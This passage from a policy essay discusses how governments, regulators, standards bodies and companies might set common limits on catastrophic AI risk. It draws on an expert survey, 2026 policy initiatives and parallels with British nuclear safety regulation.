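Many harms lack the recognisable victim count of the cyberattack example. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) covers eight kinds of risk, including discrimination, manipulation and socioeconomic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, concentrated on malicious use in an earlier draft. They widened the scope after workshops and policy developments persuaded them that harm could also build up gradually as AI spreads through important services.

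Raman and colleagues recommend thresholds for some intolerable outcomes and advise developers and governments on how to apply them. They suggest comparing a model with a suitable base case to tell a "minimal" increase in risk from a "substantial" one, leaving a safety margin, and adding qualitative judgement where numbers are inadequate. They argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. However, they present the work as a template and say that they do not explicitly draw red lines for intolerable outcomes, so a government that used it would still have to decide where to draw them.

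That advice is most useful for harms that nobody can express as deaths per year. A regulator might, for example, prohibit a hiring system that rejects qualified applicants from one ethnic group at more than a set multiple of the rate for another. The calculation would be simple, but people would disagree about what the multiple should be.

### What experts think

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts how to set such limits. Of the 379 people invited in autumn 2024, mostly from a network run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, 166 took part. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). They could skip any statement, and about 127 rated those on who should set thresholds.

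| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | +1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The statement that companies alone should set thresholds had the lowest average score in the survey. Respondents strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (+1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay within a limit (+1.44).

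They favoured a form of limit close to the British nuclear model, with a level above which risk is unacceptable (+1.25), a level below which it is broadly acceptable (+0.91), and a duty between the two to add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate (+0.90). They were neutral (0) on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because current estimates are unreliable.

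Private-sector respondents were neutral on deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others agreed with it (+0.70). Deriving thresholds this way is the central idea in Koessler and colleagues' paper, which Schuett co-wrote. Commercial interest might explain the difference, but people in companies may also have seen more closely how hard the estimates are to make.

The survey's organisers chose whom to invite, and nearly half the respondents lived in the United States or Britain. The organisers did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that the questions may have implied they were. The results are a fair guide to what informed people thought in 2024, but they predate the incidents and policy changes of 2026.

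### Who could decide

Whoever sets a common limit needs the right to choose for other people, enough knowledge to choose sensibly, and the power to make companies comply. No candidate is strong on all three.

| Decider | Legitimacy | Knowledge | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | High, since voters can replace it | Limited on technical detail | High; it can create licences and penalties |
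| Regulator | High, if it has a clear mandate | Good, with enough staff and access | High, within its mandate |
| Standards body | Low for questions of rights or catastrophe | Good on methods | Little, unless a law or contract relies on the standard |
| Industry agreement | Low | Best on the models themselves | Weak, and legally risky |
| Insurers | Low | Good for frequent harms, poor for catastrophes | Strong only where cover is compulsory |
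| Public deliberation | High, if participants represent those at risk | Needs help from experts | None of its own |

A legislature has the best claim to decide how much catastrophic risk a country should accept, because the decision depends on benefits that no technical agency can weigh. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation says it has neither the authority nor the capability to take account of national concerns such as decarbonisation or "keeping the lights on". For AI, the equivalent concern might be that a country must not fall behind its rivals. Elected politicians should have to make that argument in public, instead of leaving a company to make it on the country's behalf.

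But a legislature would be a poor choice to set a test score, which might need to change several times a year. A regulator could update the score that often, and could also combine what companies know about their models' abilities with what governments know about potential attackers, which is more than companies know. It would need far more people than the 36 in the EU AI Office's evaluation unit when the Office's powers took effect.

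Standards bodies could help by agreeing on how to run the tests and report the uncertainty, which would make companies' estimates comparable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino's doubts about the legitimacy of standards bodies apply much less to this work than to choosing a limit. Insurers could price frequent harms under a limit that someone else set.

The panels that Schuett and colleagues' respondents preferred would bring in the most points of view. But a panel that includes companies lets them vote on their own limit, and the public cannot remove its members if it chooses badly. Such a panel would work better as an adviser to a regulator that is accountable for the result.

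Some respondents worried that the public knows too little to give useful advice. That is a good reason not to ask a citizens' panel to design a cyberattack test, but people don't need to know how to train a model to say what chance of a disaster they would accept for a given benefit. British nuclear policy has used public deliberation in this way. ONR's figure for accidents that kill 100 people goes back to the 1990 Barnes report on the proposed Hinkley Point C reactor. HSE used the report's findings in its document on tolerability, and ONR turned them into a target.

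The most workable arrangement seems to be for a legislature, after public deliberation, to decide which harms to cover and set an upper limit on their risk. A regulator would then turn that limit into tests. Companies would supply evidence and could set stricter limits for themselves.

### Attempts in 2026

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies on 29 September 2026. Its commitments are voluntary, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

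Safety teams, auditors and internal controls are all matters of process. A standard for controls might require two executives to approve a release without limiting how dangerous the model can be. It would set a common limit only if it also specified a maximum level of risk for every model. Otherwise auditors would check each company against a limit it had chosen itself, as ISO/IEC 42001 auditors do. Who drafts the standards also matters, because the companies would have an obvious interest in leaving that maximum out.

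On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Burnham also wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

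That principle comes closer to a limit than anything Reuters describes in the accord, because it names an outcome that governments would not accept. But it sets no maximum probability for that outcome. Every frontier model may carry some chance of escaping control, so unless governments decide how small that chance must be, the principle would prohibit either all such models or none. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so Parliament may not settle the question soon.

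Companies could try to agree on a limit without waiting for governments, but competition law makes this risky. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel, whatever the motive. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. In its report on the case, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the Associated Press also said that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

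The suit has not established that talking about a slowdown is illegal, but the cost of defending such a case may discourage companies from discussing limits at all. Most of the antitrust experts questioned by the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because companies could use a safety exemption to keep out new competitors or raise prices. A limit set by law would avoid much of the problem, since each company could obey it without making an agreement with the others.

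### What could go wrong

A common number can create false precision. One participant in the public consultation that accompanied Schuett and colleagues' survey objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Companies would also have a reason to produce low estimates, and the 450-fold range in the cyberattack example leaves them plenty of room to do so. A regulator could reduce the problem by specifying which assumptions to use, as the National Research Council recommended for toxic chemicals, and by taking a pessimistic view when an estimate only just meets a target, as ONR does.

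The common limit might also be too high. In the example of the five developers, the yearly risks of catastrophe were 0.01%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1% and 2%, for a total of about 2.2%. If the law set a limit of 0.5% and only the company at 2% changed, the total would fall to about 0.7%. But if the other four decided that 0.5% was good enough and let their risk rise to the limit, the total would be about 2.5%, and the law would have made the public less safe. This is the best reason to combine a ceiling with a continuing duty to reduce risk below it.

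A risk limit that is too low may keep useful systems off the market and still fail to protect anyone. If no frontier developer could show that it met the limit, a government would have to stop the whole industry or ignore its own rule, and it might well ignore the rule.

Capture by industry is harder to guard against, because a regulator needs companies' knowledge and may come to share their outlook. Recent changes in British nuclear regulation show how difficult it can be to tell capture from sensible reform. The UK government is giving ONR a statutory objective to further the government's goals on growth, climate and national security, and wants safety standards applied proportionately, "including in relation to cost". In *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026), ONR welcomed nine new principles on applying ALARP that industry representatives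 had helped to write.

In July, ONR (2026) proposed to rename its numerical targets "risk indicators" and to loosen some of the lower levels. The lower level for the yearly radiation dose to a person off the site in normal operation would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts. ONR justified this change by citing the doses that occur around real sites and how accurately they can be measured. ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026) also makes operators responsible for choosing their own risk metrics and criteria, which need not match ONR's.

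So even the regulator with some of the clearest public numbers is giving operators more freedom. But the draft keeps the upper and lower levels for deaths from accidents, and ONR would still compare each site with ONR's own levels, whatever criteria the operator chose. ONR published the old and new dose figures side by side and asked the public whether they agreed with the change. It will revise the framework again after a government panel of experts reports on how much nuclear risk is tolerable.
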